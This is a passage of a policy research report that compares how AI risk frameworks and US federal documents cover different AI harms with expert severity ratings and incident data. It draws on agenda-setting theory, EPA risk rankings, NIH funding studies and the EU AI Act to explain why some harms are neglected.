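These scores are weaker evidence of neglect than the comparisons of individual harms, because AGORA leaves out the general law that governs banks and hospitals. Hung and colleagues therefore do not conclude that finance is under-regulated, but they think the gap is worth investigating because general rules may not deal with opaque automated decisions or manipulation by algorithms.

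One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. The paper describes finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud but reports that it appears in only 20% of the documents on fraud, which would be a divergence of 0.8. If the labels for fraud and weapons are swapped, that 20% refers to documents on weapons and cyberattacks, where it would be much less surprising for finance to appear so rarely.

The panel may also have been unusually alert to financial risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the panel included risk and governance staff from financial services, and that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. The bank reviewed the design but did not influence data collection or analysis. People who work in finance may simply know more about its weaknesses, but the comparison between sectors is uneven if the panel had no similar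 group from, say, hotels and restaurants, which it rated among the least vulnerable sectors.

### Incidents and experts' concerns as other yardsticks

Another way to judge which harms deserve attention is to look at the harm AI has already done. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect incidents mainly from news reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies incidents with the Repository's taxonomy and scores their harm from 1 to 5 in ten areas. Its scale and the Delphi study's come from the same CSET framework.

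The number of incidents in the tracker that caused moderate or severe harm of several kinds has risen every year since 2012, and it nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. Over the past five years, a growing proportion of these incidents have involved malicious actors, a domain that covers fraud, disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks. This supports the attention that frameworks and federal documents give to misuse. The increase in reports is harder to interpret, because more people now use AI and more journalists write about it.

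Incident records are more likely to include harms that happen on a particular day to an identifiable victim. One Delphi participant, quoted by PPC Land, gave an example of a harm they would miss. If generative AI put 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 out of work for a year, they would lose $10 million together, enough to count as "substantial" on the study's scale. Yet each designer might lose one client at a time, and no newspaper would report an AI incident. The growing power of a few companies and the electricity use of data centres are similarly hard to record as incidents.

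Incident records also can't show how likely an unprecedented disaster is. Nobody has used AI to cause a pandemic, and an estimate based only on past events would put that risk at zero until someone did. A low incident count is therefore poor evidence that a slow or very rare harm is minor. Incident records are more useful for common harms like fraud, because they show that the harm is real without relying on forecasts.

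The Delphi study has a further measure that does not depend on the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues showed all 272 experts the full list of 24 risks and let them pick up to three that concerned them most. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

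Power centralization ranks high on both measures. Only 80 people rated its severity, and they had declared themselves knowledgeable about it. But the whole panel, most of whom had claimed no expertise in it, put it second, which makes it less likely that the 80 raters were exaggerating the importance of their own subject.

Other risks rank very differently by severity and by how common they are as concerns. Competitive dynamics is practically level with weapons for average severity but is not among the five most common concerns. Overreliance ranks 20th by severity but eighth among concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may come to mind for reasons other than severity, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not capture. The 82 federal documents on overreliance look excessive given its severity rank but quite reasonable given its rank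 among concerns.

Loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts, is among the top three concerns of more than a fifth of the experts, but it is not one of the five most severe risks. Only 6% of federal documents and 16% of the Repository's frameworks mention it. It is probably neglected if coverage should follow experts' concerns, but the case is less clear if coverage should follow average severity.

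### Weaknesses in the severity ratings

The participants may worry more than other experts do. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels, direct invitations and referrals from other participants. They invited 826 people through these channels, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. About two-thirds of those who gave an affiliation were from universities and other research organisations. Only 12 people worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies.

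The estimates are high. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, though for a catastrophe with 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, a 10% estimate would be consistent with a platform forecast as low as 1%.

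A bias such as pessimism would affect the comparison between harms only if it were stronger for some risks than for others. If every expert doubled every probability, the order would stay the same. The bias could be uneven because different people rated different risks. The 34 experts who rated environmental harm may be more worried about their subject than the 163 who rated lack of transparency are about theirs.

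The severity ratings may also be uneven because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, experts may find the scale's thresholds easier to picture for security than for gradual social change. It is much harder, for example, to say when the decline of trade unions becomes "severe" than to rate a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. If this led experts to underrate slow harms, then inequality, environmental damage and concentrated power are even more severe than their ratings indicate, and their low coverage is even harder to justify.

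But the scale may have exaggerated some of the same harms. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Power centralization could qualify for level 5 in several ways, because it could damage the economy and also weaken democracy and civil rights. One level 5 criterion, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", has no number attached, so experts could choose it without picturing a million deaths. However, Saeri and colleagues say that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths, in which case the scale understates it, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

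The financial thresholds caused other difficulties. In pilot tests with six experts, Saeri and colleagues found that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which was then the threshold for catastrophe. They raised that threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose. "Substantial" began at $1 million, a tiny sum for the whole world over five years. That low threshold may be one reason the averages cluster around the middle of the scale.

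Experts were also unsure what to compare AI with. One participant discussed a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive transplants. Its errors might contribute to dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. An expert could count all the deaths, or only those that the better test would have prevented. Saeri and colleagues did not specify which in their instructions, so two experts who agreed on the facts could have given different ratings. The problem is likely to be worst for harms like discrimination and inequality, which existed long before AI.

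Finally, the main sources of evidence come from overlapping groups of people and organizations. Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and Neil Thompson co-authored the Repository, the Delphi study and the federal count. The severity scale came partly from Simon Mylius, who also co-authored the federal count, and partly from CSET, which also maintains AGORA. Rokas Gipiškis co-authored the Delphi study and was lead author of the widest framework in the Repository.

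Coverage can be compared with severity because both use the same 24 categories, but a badly drawn category distorts both sides of the comparison. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" is the clearest case. Some experts may have rated it highly because they fear a dictatorship, and others because they expect poor countries to miss out. The coverage count has the same ambiguity, so nobody can tell whether the ratings and the count refer to the same half of the category. Franklin's smaller count used different categories and also found little coverage of economic harms, which makes it less likely that the taxonomy created the low coverage. No independent panel has provided a similar check on the high severity ratings for those harms.

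### AI welfare

AI welfare and rights has the lowest coverage of any subdomain, but whether it is neglected depends on its severity, which the Delphi study could not measure.

Since the severity scale had no column for harm to AI systems, Saeri and colleagues told the 48 experts who rated this risk to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The next-to-worst level in that column describes near-total suppression of the rights of up to millions of people. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for software that a company can copy a million times, or whether two copies count as two victims. The experts found it difficult to adapt the scale, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk.

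The other questions had the same defect. The survey asked who was vulnerable to each risk but did not list AI systems among those who could be harmed. When it asked who was responsible for AI welfare, some experts considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans. For these reasons, Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts. However, they still included it in their headline finding that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, although they advise readers not to rely on the AI welfare rating.

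Hung and colleagues included AI welfare in their sector scores. No federal document mentions it, so every sector's coverage of it is zero and the sector's whole vulnerability rating for it counts as a gap. When they repeated the analysis without AI welfare, finance still had the largest gap in attention, and only a few sectors with similar scores changed places.

A separate column for harm to AI systems would make the question clearer, but experts would still have to estimate how likely it is that AI systems can be harmed. An expert who thought this impossible would put all 100 points on "negligible", while one who thought it likely might put most of the points on "catastrophic", given the number of systems in use. An average would describe neither view, so for this risk the spread of opinion would be more informative than a single severity score.

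## Agenda-setting research and evidence from other fields

Political scientists and sociologists studied agenda-setting, the process by which governments act on some problems and ignore others, long before AI risk frameworks existed. Much of their evidence comes from pollution and disease, where severity is easier to measure than for AI, and even there attention is only loosely related to severity. In 2019, for example, the harm a disease did in the United States explained 29% of the variation in federal research funding between diseases. We can't use such results to explain why AI frameworks neglect particular harms, since budgets and laws differ from lists, which take almost no effort to extend. But the theories behind them include specific reasons for neglect, which we can compare with the AI evidence.

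### Attention that rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article on the American environmental movement. At first, a bad condition exists, but only specialists and the people it hurts take much notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd as an example of such an event. Next, people discover how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored and another problem draws their attention. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm often survive.

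Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, namely those that hurt a minority much more than everyone else, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. Discrimination by hiring software seems to fit, because it hurts a minority and employers benefit from cheap screening. If Downs was right, a harm of this kind should stay on risk lists long after press coverage fades, because the alarm led to laws and offices that still exist. A harm that never caused alarm would not have those laws and offices to keep it listed.

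Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. These changes usually take an explicit decision, so they are a better sign of political attention than budgets, which can grow without one. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, with between 29% (natural resources) and 67% (environment) of its changes. The lower figure is not far above 20%, the lowest possible share for the peak of five decades.

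Their evidence that attention has lasting effects is more useful. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. However, they counted the twelve and a half years from 1970 to mid-1982 as a single decade, which inflates some of the later totals. Transport had 22 changes after its 1960s peak, or about 1.8 a year, down from 2.2 a year before the peak. But in welfare, which also peaked in the 1960s, the yearly rate roughly doubled.

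Peters and Hogwood also used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of 12 policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the next decade. We would expect this if governments respond to public attention, but the study did not measure how bad the problems were, so the attention may have been quite well directed.

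### Problems, solutions and politics

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews over four years with people in and around the US government who worked on health or transport. He concluded that problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately, and he called them three streams.

Officials learn about problems from statistics, sudden events and complaints about existing programmes. Meanwhile, specialists in universities, agencies and think tanks develop proposals, often years before a problem arises that they could address. A proposal survives if it is technically workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. Political conditions change separately, with elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Governments act when someone connects the problem, the proposal and the politics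 during a "policy window", a short period when action is possible. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they may wait years with a proposal ready.

On this account, a severe harm can get little attention because nobody has worked out a remedy for it. A security specialist can offer legislators a tested set of controls as soon as a bill comes up, but someone who worries that a few companies will control powerful AI may have nothing to propose except breaking them up, which is complicated and which the companies would oppose. This explanation is consistent with federal documents covering security flaws much more than concentrated power. The Delphi experts expected reasonable efforts to reduce the danger of concentrated power, but it could still be true that nobody has drafted a proposal a committee could adopt.

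### Competition for limited space

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee can hold only so many hearings. A problem also needs drama to keep getting attention, so its promoters have to find new developments once the audience has heard the old ones. Success in one arena helps in the others, for instance when journalists report on a hearing.

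Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a 2015 summary by Geels and Penna of the resulting hierarchy. A few problems reach celebrity status, communities of professionals and activists sustain attention to a larger number, and most remain marginal.

A problem can therefore lose attention without becoming less serious, because another problem has displaced it. Among AI risk lists, this should be clearest where space is scarce. A company that promises to test for a danger needs staff to run the tests, while a researcher can quickly add a row to a taxonomy. Summing the coverage shares in the AI Risk Repository gives an average of about 7.7 subdomains per framework in the 2024 version and 8.4 in the 2026 version. The average rose slightly, which we would not expect if every new harm displaced an old one. Competition may matter more for how deeply frameworks cover each harm, since detailed treatment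 takes work.

### Keeping an issue off the agenda

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people use power to stop disputes from arising as well as to win them, so some problems never compete for attention. They were objecting to the many political scientists, notably Robert Dahl in a study of New Haven, who judged who had power by seeing who won open disputes. They gave the example of a professor who plans to attack a college policy at a faculty meeting but then keeps quiet, so the minutes would show no conflict. The professor may fear looking disloyal, expect no support, or think the college will never change.

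They later called this kind of outcome a nondecision. People who benefit from existing arrangements can confine debate to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values and procedures, and they may not have to do anything visible. This suggests that AI frameworks will omit harms whose remedies would be expensive for the people who write, fund or approve the frameworks, and that the omission will leave few traces because no one has to argue against a subject that never comes up. By contrast, the White House made an ordinary decision when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change, and Dahl's method would have detected it.

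A nondecision is very hard to tell apart from a lack of interest. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept was suggestive but not a useful analytic tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could provide everything it required. He also argued that it confused covert control with the general bias of institutions. Bachrach and Baratz defended themselves the same year in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, but a book from 1971 is a better guide to testing their idea.

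Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both with very dirty air. East Chicago, where several companies had plants, adopted pollution controls in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had done little open lobbying, and concluded that its reputation for power had been enough to discourage action. Because two cities will always differ in other ways, he also compared a larger group of American cities. The comparison matters because it could have contradicted the theory, for example if Gary had acted first.

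An equivalent study of AI would compare authors who know about the same harms but have different things to lose. The Repository's frameworks, which come mostly from researchers, mention concentrated power far more often than federal documents do. This difference is consistent with Bachrach and Baratz's argument, but it could also arise because researchers and legislators write different things, for different readers and purposes.

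### Alarm that feeds on itself

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, built on the availability heuristic, a finding from psychology that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples. If many people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, the danger seems more plausible, and more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein called this loop an availability cascade, and it usually starts with a striking event.

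People join a cascade for two reasons. Some have little information and sensibly assume that others know more (an informational cascade). Others have doubts but repeat the dominant view to win approval or avoid criticism (a reputational cascade). Activists, officials and companies can try to start a cascade by drawing attention to well-chosen cases. Kuran and Sunstein stressed that these campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-ignored problems, but their main examples were alarms they considered excessive, including the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State.

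A small calculation, based on a model that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published in 1992, shows how the same process could produce neglect. Suppose authors decide one after another whether a harm is serious enough to list. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and each can see the earlier lists but not the evidence behind them. Authors go by their own evidence whenever it would break or create a tie. If the first two authors leave the harm out, the third will too, even with evidence that it is serious, because two apparent judgements outweigh one. Everyone afterwards will do the same, and their lists will add no information. For a harm that really is serious, the chance that the authors settle on leaving it out is

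0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 31%

If 74 authors, one for each framework in the Repository, had each relied on their own evidence, a majority would have been right about 95% of the time. Real authors read the literature, so the comparison exaggerates how much they depend on each other. But it explains why 74 lists that agree are weaker evidence than 74 independent judgements. Kuran and Sunstein noted that cascades can also stay within one group, such as activists, and the people who write AI taxonomies are a small group.

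Anonymity can separate the two motives because it removes the reputational one but leaves the informational one. If authors leave out concentrated power because they are afraid to mention it, experts should rate it higher in an anonymous survey than its coverage would suggest, and in the Delphi study they did. This is only weak evidence of fear, since the experts did not write the federal documents.

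### An agency ranks its own risks

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Lee Thomas, commissioned a study of whether the agency was working on the right problems. About 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems, from radon to oil spills, and published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials. They did not combine the four rankings, because that would have meant deciding how much ecological damage is as bad as a case of cancer.

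Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its results with opinion polls in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The Roper Organization's polls from 1984 to 1986 gave a public ranking of 15 problems. Chemical waste disposal came first and chemical plant accidents third, but the experts considered both medium or low risks. The experts ranked indoor air pollution and chemicals in consumer products high for health risk, and global warming high for ecological and welfare risk, but the public ranked these problems tenth, eleventh and last. *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure* reports that indoor radon was one of the two problems at the top of the cancer ranking.

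The EPA's priorities and legal powers matched public opinion more closely than they matched its own experts' risk estimates. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later reported the same about the EPA's funding, citing a 1990 review by 39 scientists and other experts whom the EPA's Science Advisory Board had brought together. That review started from *Unfinished Business*, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

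Allen thought that the public had less information than the experts, and also that people overestimate dramatic dangers with someone to blame and underestimate familiar ones that kill people one at a time. People can blame the owner of a waste dump, but radon seeps out of the ground, and the benefits of household chemicals are obvious to anyone who uses them. However, the public's answers about chemical waste were not far from the experts' view that dumps are very dangerous for the few people who live near them. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought there was any close enough to threaten their own health.

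The two groups were also answering different questions. The experts estimated total harm to the country, while the public cared about whether a risk was voluntary, familiar and fair. Thomas acknowledged that the ranking left out those qualities. The same difference could arise with AI, where a reader of the Delphi ratings may reasonably want more rules against discrimination than its severity score would justify, because the victims did not choose the risk and other people benefit from it.

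The experts ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already controlling it. This is another reason not to treat the mismatch as a list of mistakes. The severity ratings for AI have the same limitation because they also assume that existing practices continue.

Law probably explains some of the match with public opinion. Thomas pointed out that the EPA's budget had to cover whatever its statutes required, and Congress tends to pass statutes when voters are alarmed. Congress created the Superfund programme for cleaning up waste sites in 1980, two years after Love Canal became national news. An official who worked on waste in 1987 because a statute required it was also responding indirectly to that alarm. Law and public events are therefore not entirely separate explanations of which AI harms get attention.

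Global warming shows how quickly a ranking can change. It was last in the Roper polls, and Allen guessed that people would rank it much higher if they knew more about it. Scientists' warnings alone had failed to bring it wide public attention, but the heat and drought of the summer of 1988 did, even though the physical danger had hardly changed since 1986.

Risk rankings have political uses too. According to a page from Louisiana State University's law school, *Unfinished Business* later became "a cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections.

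### Research money and the burden of disease

Medical research is probably the best test of whether attention follows severity, because researchers can measure both funding and illness. They usually measure illness in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared the burden of 29 diseases with their 1996 funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than their burden would predict, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a group of lung diseases common among smokers), perinatal conditions and peptic ulcer received less.

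*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) reports that DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding in that study. Other measures of burden explained less, and for some diseases they led to different conclusions about whether funding was too high or too low. By 2006, DALYs explained only 33%, although an official review in 1998 had recommended that the NIH give burden more weight.

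Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, repeated the exercise with 46 diseases. Their simplest model was

ln(2019 funding) = constant + 0.546 × ln(2019 burden)

In a model that predicts funding from disease burden, a disease with twice the burden of another would receive about 46% more money, since 2 to the power of 0.546 is 1.46. This model explained 29% of the variation in funding, while a model that used only each disease's funding in 2008 explained 88%. When a single model included both predictors, along with burden in 2008 and health spending, only past funding was statistically significant. Changes in burden between 2008 and 2019 were almost uncorrelated with changes in funding (r = 0.08).

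At the extremes, the NIH in 2019 spent about $7,300 on HIV/AIDS research for every DALY the disease caused in the United States, and about $22 per DALY on COPD. The American burden of HIV is low partly because earlier research produced good treatments, and many more people have the disease in other countries, so the gap does not prove that the HIV money was wasted. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* notes that the NIH also considers scientific opportunity, so nobody should expect funding to match burden exactly. Ballreich and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the same diseases have offered the best opportunities for more than a decade. They think the more likely reason is that researchers and officials who have built their careers on certain diseases defend the funding.

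Inertia should be added to the five explanations set out at the start for why some AI harms are neglected. Authors who begin from an earlier taxonomy inherit its omissions unless they test it against risks from other sources and add categories, as the Repository's team did. If they only revise the old list, they have less reason to notice what is missing.

Funding priorities can change after long periods of inertia, though not necessarily because of evidence on severity. Funding for research on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to almost $2.4 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation, while their share of the total disease burden rose by only 4%. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, attribute the increase to a deliberate decision by Congress. They add that some researchers began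 to mention Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. A sudden rise in documents about an AI risk could likewise include some relabelled work.

Carter and Gevorkian's results show how much the method matters. Like Ballreich and colleagues, they compared NIH funding with disease burden, but for 26 diseases and without taking logarithms. In 2019, no measure of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in funding, compared with 29% in Ballreich and colleagues' study. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of a few very well funded diseases. Without logarithms, a single outlier can hide a relationship that holds for most of the other diseases, and Carter and Gevorkian had already excluded HIV/AIDS for this reason. The two studies also covered different sets of diseases, so we can't attribute the whole gap to logarithms. Taking logarithms doesn't affect a rank correlation,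 like the one for AI risks in the previous section, because it doesn't change the order.

### Divided experts and powerful gatekeepers

Funding studies can show that a disease gets less attention than its burden would suggest, but not how that happened. In *Generation of Political Priority for Global Health Initiatives* (2007), Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith studied one case in detail, the international campaign to prevent maternal deaths, which began in 1987. More than 500,000 women were dying each year from complications of pregnancy and childbirth, but after twenty years the campaign had won much less political support than its founders had hoped.

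Shiffman and Smith sorted the possible reasons into 11 factors under four headings: the power of the people involved, the ideas they use, the political context, and the characteristics of the issue. Severity is only one of the 11. The campaign's specialists lacked a strong central institution and had disagreed for years about what to do, including whether to train traditional birth attendants or concentrate on emergency care in hospitals. Maternal deaths are also hard to count in countries that do not register deaths reliably, so campaigners had trouble showing governments whether there had been any progress.

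By analogy, an AI harm would get more coverage when its specialists agree on a definition, a measurement and a remedy. Concentrated power is at a disadvantage here because its category in the standard taxonomy also covers unequal access to AI's benefits.

A list of 11 factors can explain almost any outcome, because at least one of them will usually fit. Shiffman and Smith also examined only one campaign, which they already knew had struggled. Shiffman and other colleagues later addressed some of these weaknesses by comparing pairs of problems, such as tobacco with alcohol and tuberculosis with pneumonia. If two problems do similar damage but get very different amounts of attention, severity can't be the main reason for the difference.

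In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter studies the organisations that decide which causes others will support in human security, a field that covers threats to people's safety and rights, especially in war. Carpenter calls the few organisations at the centre of this network, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, gatekeepers. Smaller groups, donors and governments treat an issue as legitimate when a gatekeeper takes it up, and an issue usually fails to gain support if a gatekeeper declines it.

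In focus groups run by Carpenter and colleagues, practitioners named five kinds of reasons for taking up an issue. When judging particular issues, they relied most consistently on two of these, the nature of the issue and its connections within the network. They asked, for instance, whether an issue overlapped with another organisation's work or would complicate an existing campaign. A serious harm can therefore be neglected because it falls between two organisations' areas and each assumes it is the other's responsibility.

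One of Carpenter's cases is about AI. In 2009 a group of roboticists and philosophers formed a committee to argue for limits on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The major disarmament organisations showed little interest at first. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and in April 2013 a coalition launched an international campaign. No famous disaster had occurred in between. This timing is hard to explain with theories that depend on a shocking event, but Carpenter's account explains it quite well.

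It is less clear that the gatekeeper caused the change. Human Rights Watch may have noticed growing interest and joined slightly ahead of everyone else. Practitioners in a focus group may also describe their decisions as tidier than they really are. Carpenter's method has one clear advantage over studies of successful campaigns, because it includes causes that the gatekeepers turned down.

Other researchers have applied agenda-setting research to AI policy more directly. Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk argued in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019) that people who want to reduce AI risk should study how policy gets made, including how issues reach the agenda. In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI and varied the content. Legislators engaged about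 as much with stories as with expert information, and more with either than with a basic description of the organisation that had sent the email. Engagement here meant actions such as opening an email or following a link, which require much less commitment than drafting a bill.

### Explaining outcomes after the fact

The most common complaint about agenda-setting theories is that they can explain any outcome afterwards but predict little. Using Kingdon's theory, for example, a researcher can attribute a law's passage to an open policy window, and its failure to a closed window or to nobody having connected the streams. In a 2016 review of 311 published applications of the theory, Michael Jones and colleagues found that researchers often used its concepts loosely and inconsistently, which makes their results harder to combine.

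Kingdon noted that some policy windows open on schedule, for example when a law comes up for renewal or a new administration takes office. A researcher can therefore record in advance which harms have a proposal ready, then check which ones enter the final text. Predicting the outcome this way would be much more convincing than explaining it afterwards. AI policy offers several scheduled windows, including NIST's current revision of its framework.

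Downs's critics have also objected that he treated issues as separate, when one issue can raise or suppress attention to another. For example, alarm about Chinese AI may increase attention to security and reduce attention to the electricity use of data centres. Peters and Hogwood also found his stages ambiguous, because he did not say whether governments act before or after the public discovers the costs. Once governments have set up an agency, it has staff and clients who will defend it.

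A critic of Kuran and Sunstein can ask who decides when an alarm is excessive. They wanted to give scientific review and cost-benefit analysis a larger role and to protect civil servants from sudden public demands. But they accepted that political judgements should also reflect people's considered values, and that joining a cascade can be rational for someone with little information. Their theory describes how alarm spreads, but judging whether it spreads too far requires a separate estimate of the danger, and for AI those estimates are uncertain.

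The theories also overlap, so a single case can seem to confirm several of them. If a scandal leads to a law and the law leads to new entries in frameworks, the case could fit the theories of Downs, Kingdon, and Kuran and Sunstein. The table therefore pairs each expectation with a finding that would count against it.

| Account | Harms that should get more coverage | What would count against it |
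|---|---|---|
| Attention cycle (Downs) | Those that once alarmed the public, even after interest fades | Coverage returns to its old level after the alarm |
| Three streams (Kingdon) | Those with a workable proposal ready when a text comes up for revision | Harms without remedies enter revised texts just as often |
| Limited space (Hilgartner and Bosk) | Dramatic ones, at the expense of others | Short lists gain new harms and no other harm loses space |
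| Nondecisions (Bachrach and Baratz) | Those whose remedies cost the authors and their backers little | Authors with opposite interests leave out the same harms |
| Availability cascades (Kuran and Sunstein) | Those with vivid examples that many people repeat | Coverage rises before any such example exists |
| Agreement among specialists (Shiffman and Smith) | Those with an agreed definition, measurement and remedy | Equally severe harms get equal coverage even when their specialists disagree |
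| Gatekeepers (Carpenter) | Those that a central organisation has taken up | Many smaller organisations take up a harm before any central one does |
| Inertia (Ballreich and colleagues) | Those on earlier lists | Lists change soon after new evidence on severity appears |

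## Legal histories and the effect of existing law

Existing law can increase coverage of an AI harm by supplying a definition, a regulator and penalties that drafters can borrow. It can also reduce coverage, when drafters decide that a new rule would only duplicate an old one. Drafting records from the European Union and California contain examples of both effects. They also show lawmakers listing a danger that no earlier law dealt with, a model escaping its developer's control, so precedent can explain only part of the pattern.

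### Testing both effects on the federal counts

Hung and colleagues argue that risks get more mentions, and probably more practical detail, when they fit established regulatory categories such as privacy and security. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests the same about the larger archive, but only as one of several possible reasons. The number of mentions fits this argument, with security in 332 of the 684 federal documents and privacy in 184. However, the level of detail doesn't fit, since privacy ranks 15th and security 17th for detail among the 23 subdomains that at least one document mentions.

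Unfair discrimination is a bigger problem for the argument. Congress banned discrimination in employment, housing and lending in the 1960s and 1970s, and courts and agencies have interpreted those bans ever since. Yet only 87 documents mention this subdomain. There are also 84 mentions of a neighbouring subdomain, "unequal performance across groups", which covers systems that work worse for some people than for others. Even if no document mentioned both, the total would be 171, still fewer than for privacy. Of the documents that mention discrimination, 43% treat it in detail, which is an unusually high share. Civil rights law may have helped authors write about discrimination in detail, but it did not lead many to cover it.

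Environmental, labour and competition law are also long established, but environmental harm, inequality and concentrated power each appear in fewer than 40 documents. Dangerous capabilities, which had no regulatory category of their own until recently, appear in 123. Existing law on a subject is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for documents to cover it.

A narrower version of the argument, that a law may help only if it already applies to software, is more plausible. Since 2002, federal agencies have had to assess the privacy effects of new computer systems and keep them secure, so someone writing a bill on government AI can extend those duties. Air pollution law, by contrast, applies to power stations regardless of how their electricity is used, and a bill about AI has no obvious place for it. This version fits the archive, which has many documents about the government's own use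 of AI. It still doesn't explain discrimination, because civil rights law applies to a hiring decision whether a person or a program makes it.

The count might instead be low because the old ban already applies to hiring software, so legislators may see no need for another. Hung and colleagues suggest that a wish to avoid overlapping rules could explain thin coverage more generally. Two heavily regulated sectors, finance and health care, seem to fit, with 93 and 170 documents. But if regulation alone determined coverage, lightly regulated sectors would get more of it, and arts and entertainment appear in only 47 documents, and accommodation and food services in 33. Hung and colleagues think slow adoption of AI may explain the low figure for hotels and restaurants. Regulation may still have reduced the figure for finance, but other causes matter too.

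The two effects are also hard to refute together, because a high count can be taken as evidence for one and a low count as evidence for the other. The United States has privacy statutes for areas such as health records and credit reports but no general one for private companies. The 184 documents on privacy could exist because those statutes supplied a model, or because they left so much uncovered. Drafting records are more useful than counts because drafters sometimes explain why they included a harm or left it out.

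### Product law and the EU AI Act's high-risk list

Article 6 of the AI Act, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One relies on product-safety law and applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws cover and that an outside body must check before sale. Those laws are listed in *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu and include directives on toys, recreational boats and lifts. The drafters therefore did not have to work out for themselves which machines can injure people. For example, an AI system that controls a lift's emergency brake is high-risk because EU law already required independent checks on lift brakes.

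A system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring people, detecting exam fraud and predicting crimes. Most of the listed uses threaten rights that EU law already protects, including the right not to suffer discrimination. A system on this list is exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk to the health, safety or fundamental rights of "natural persons", meaning human beings.

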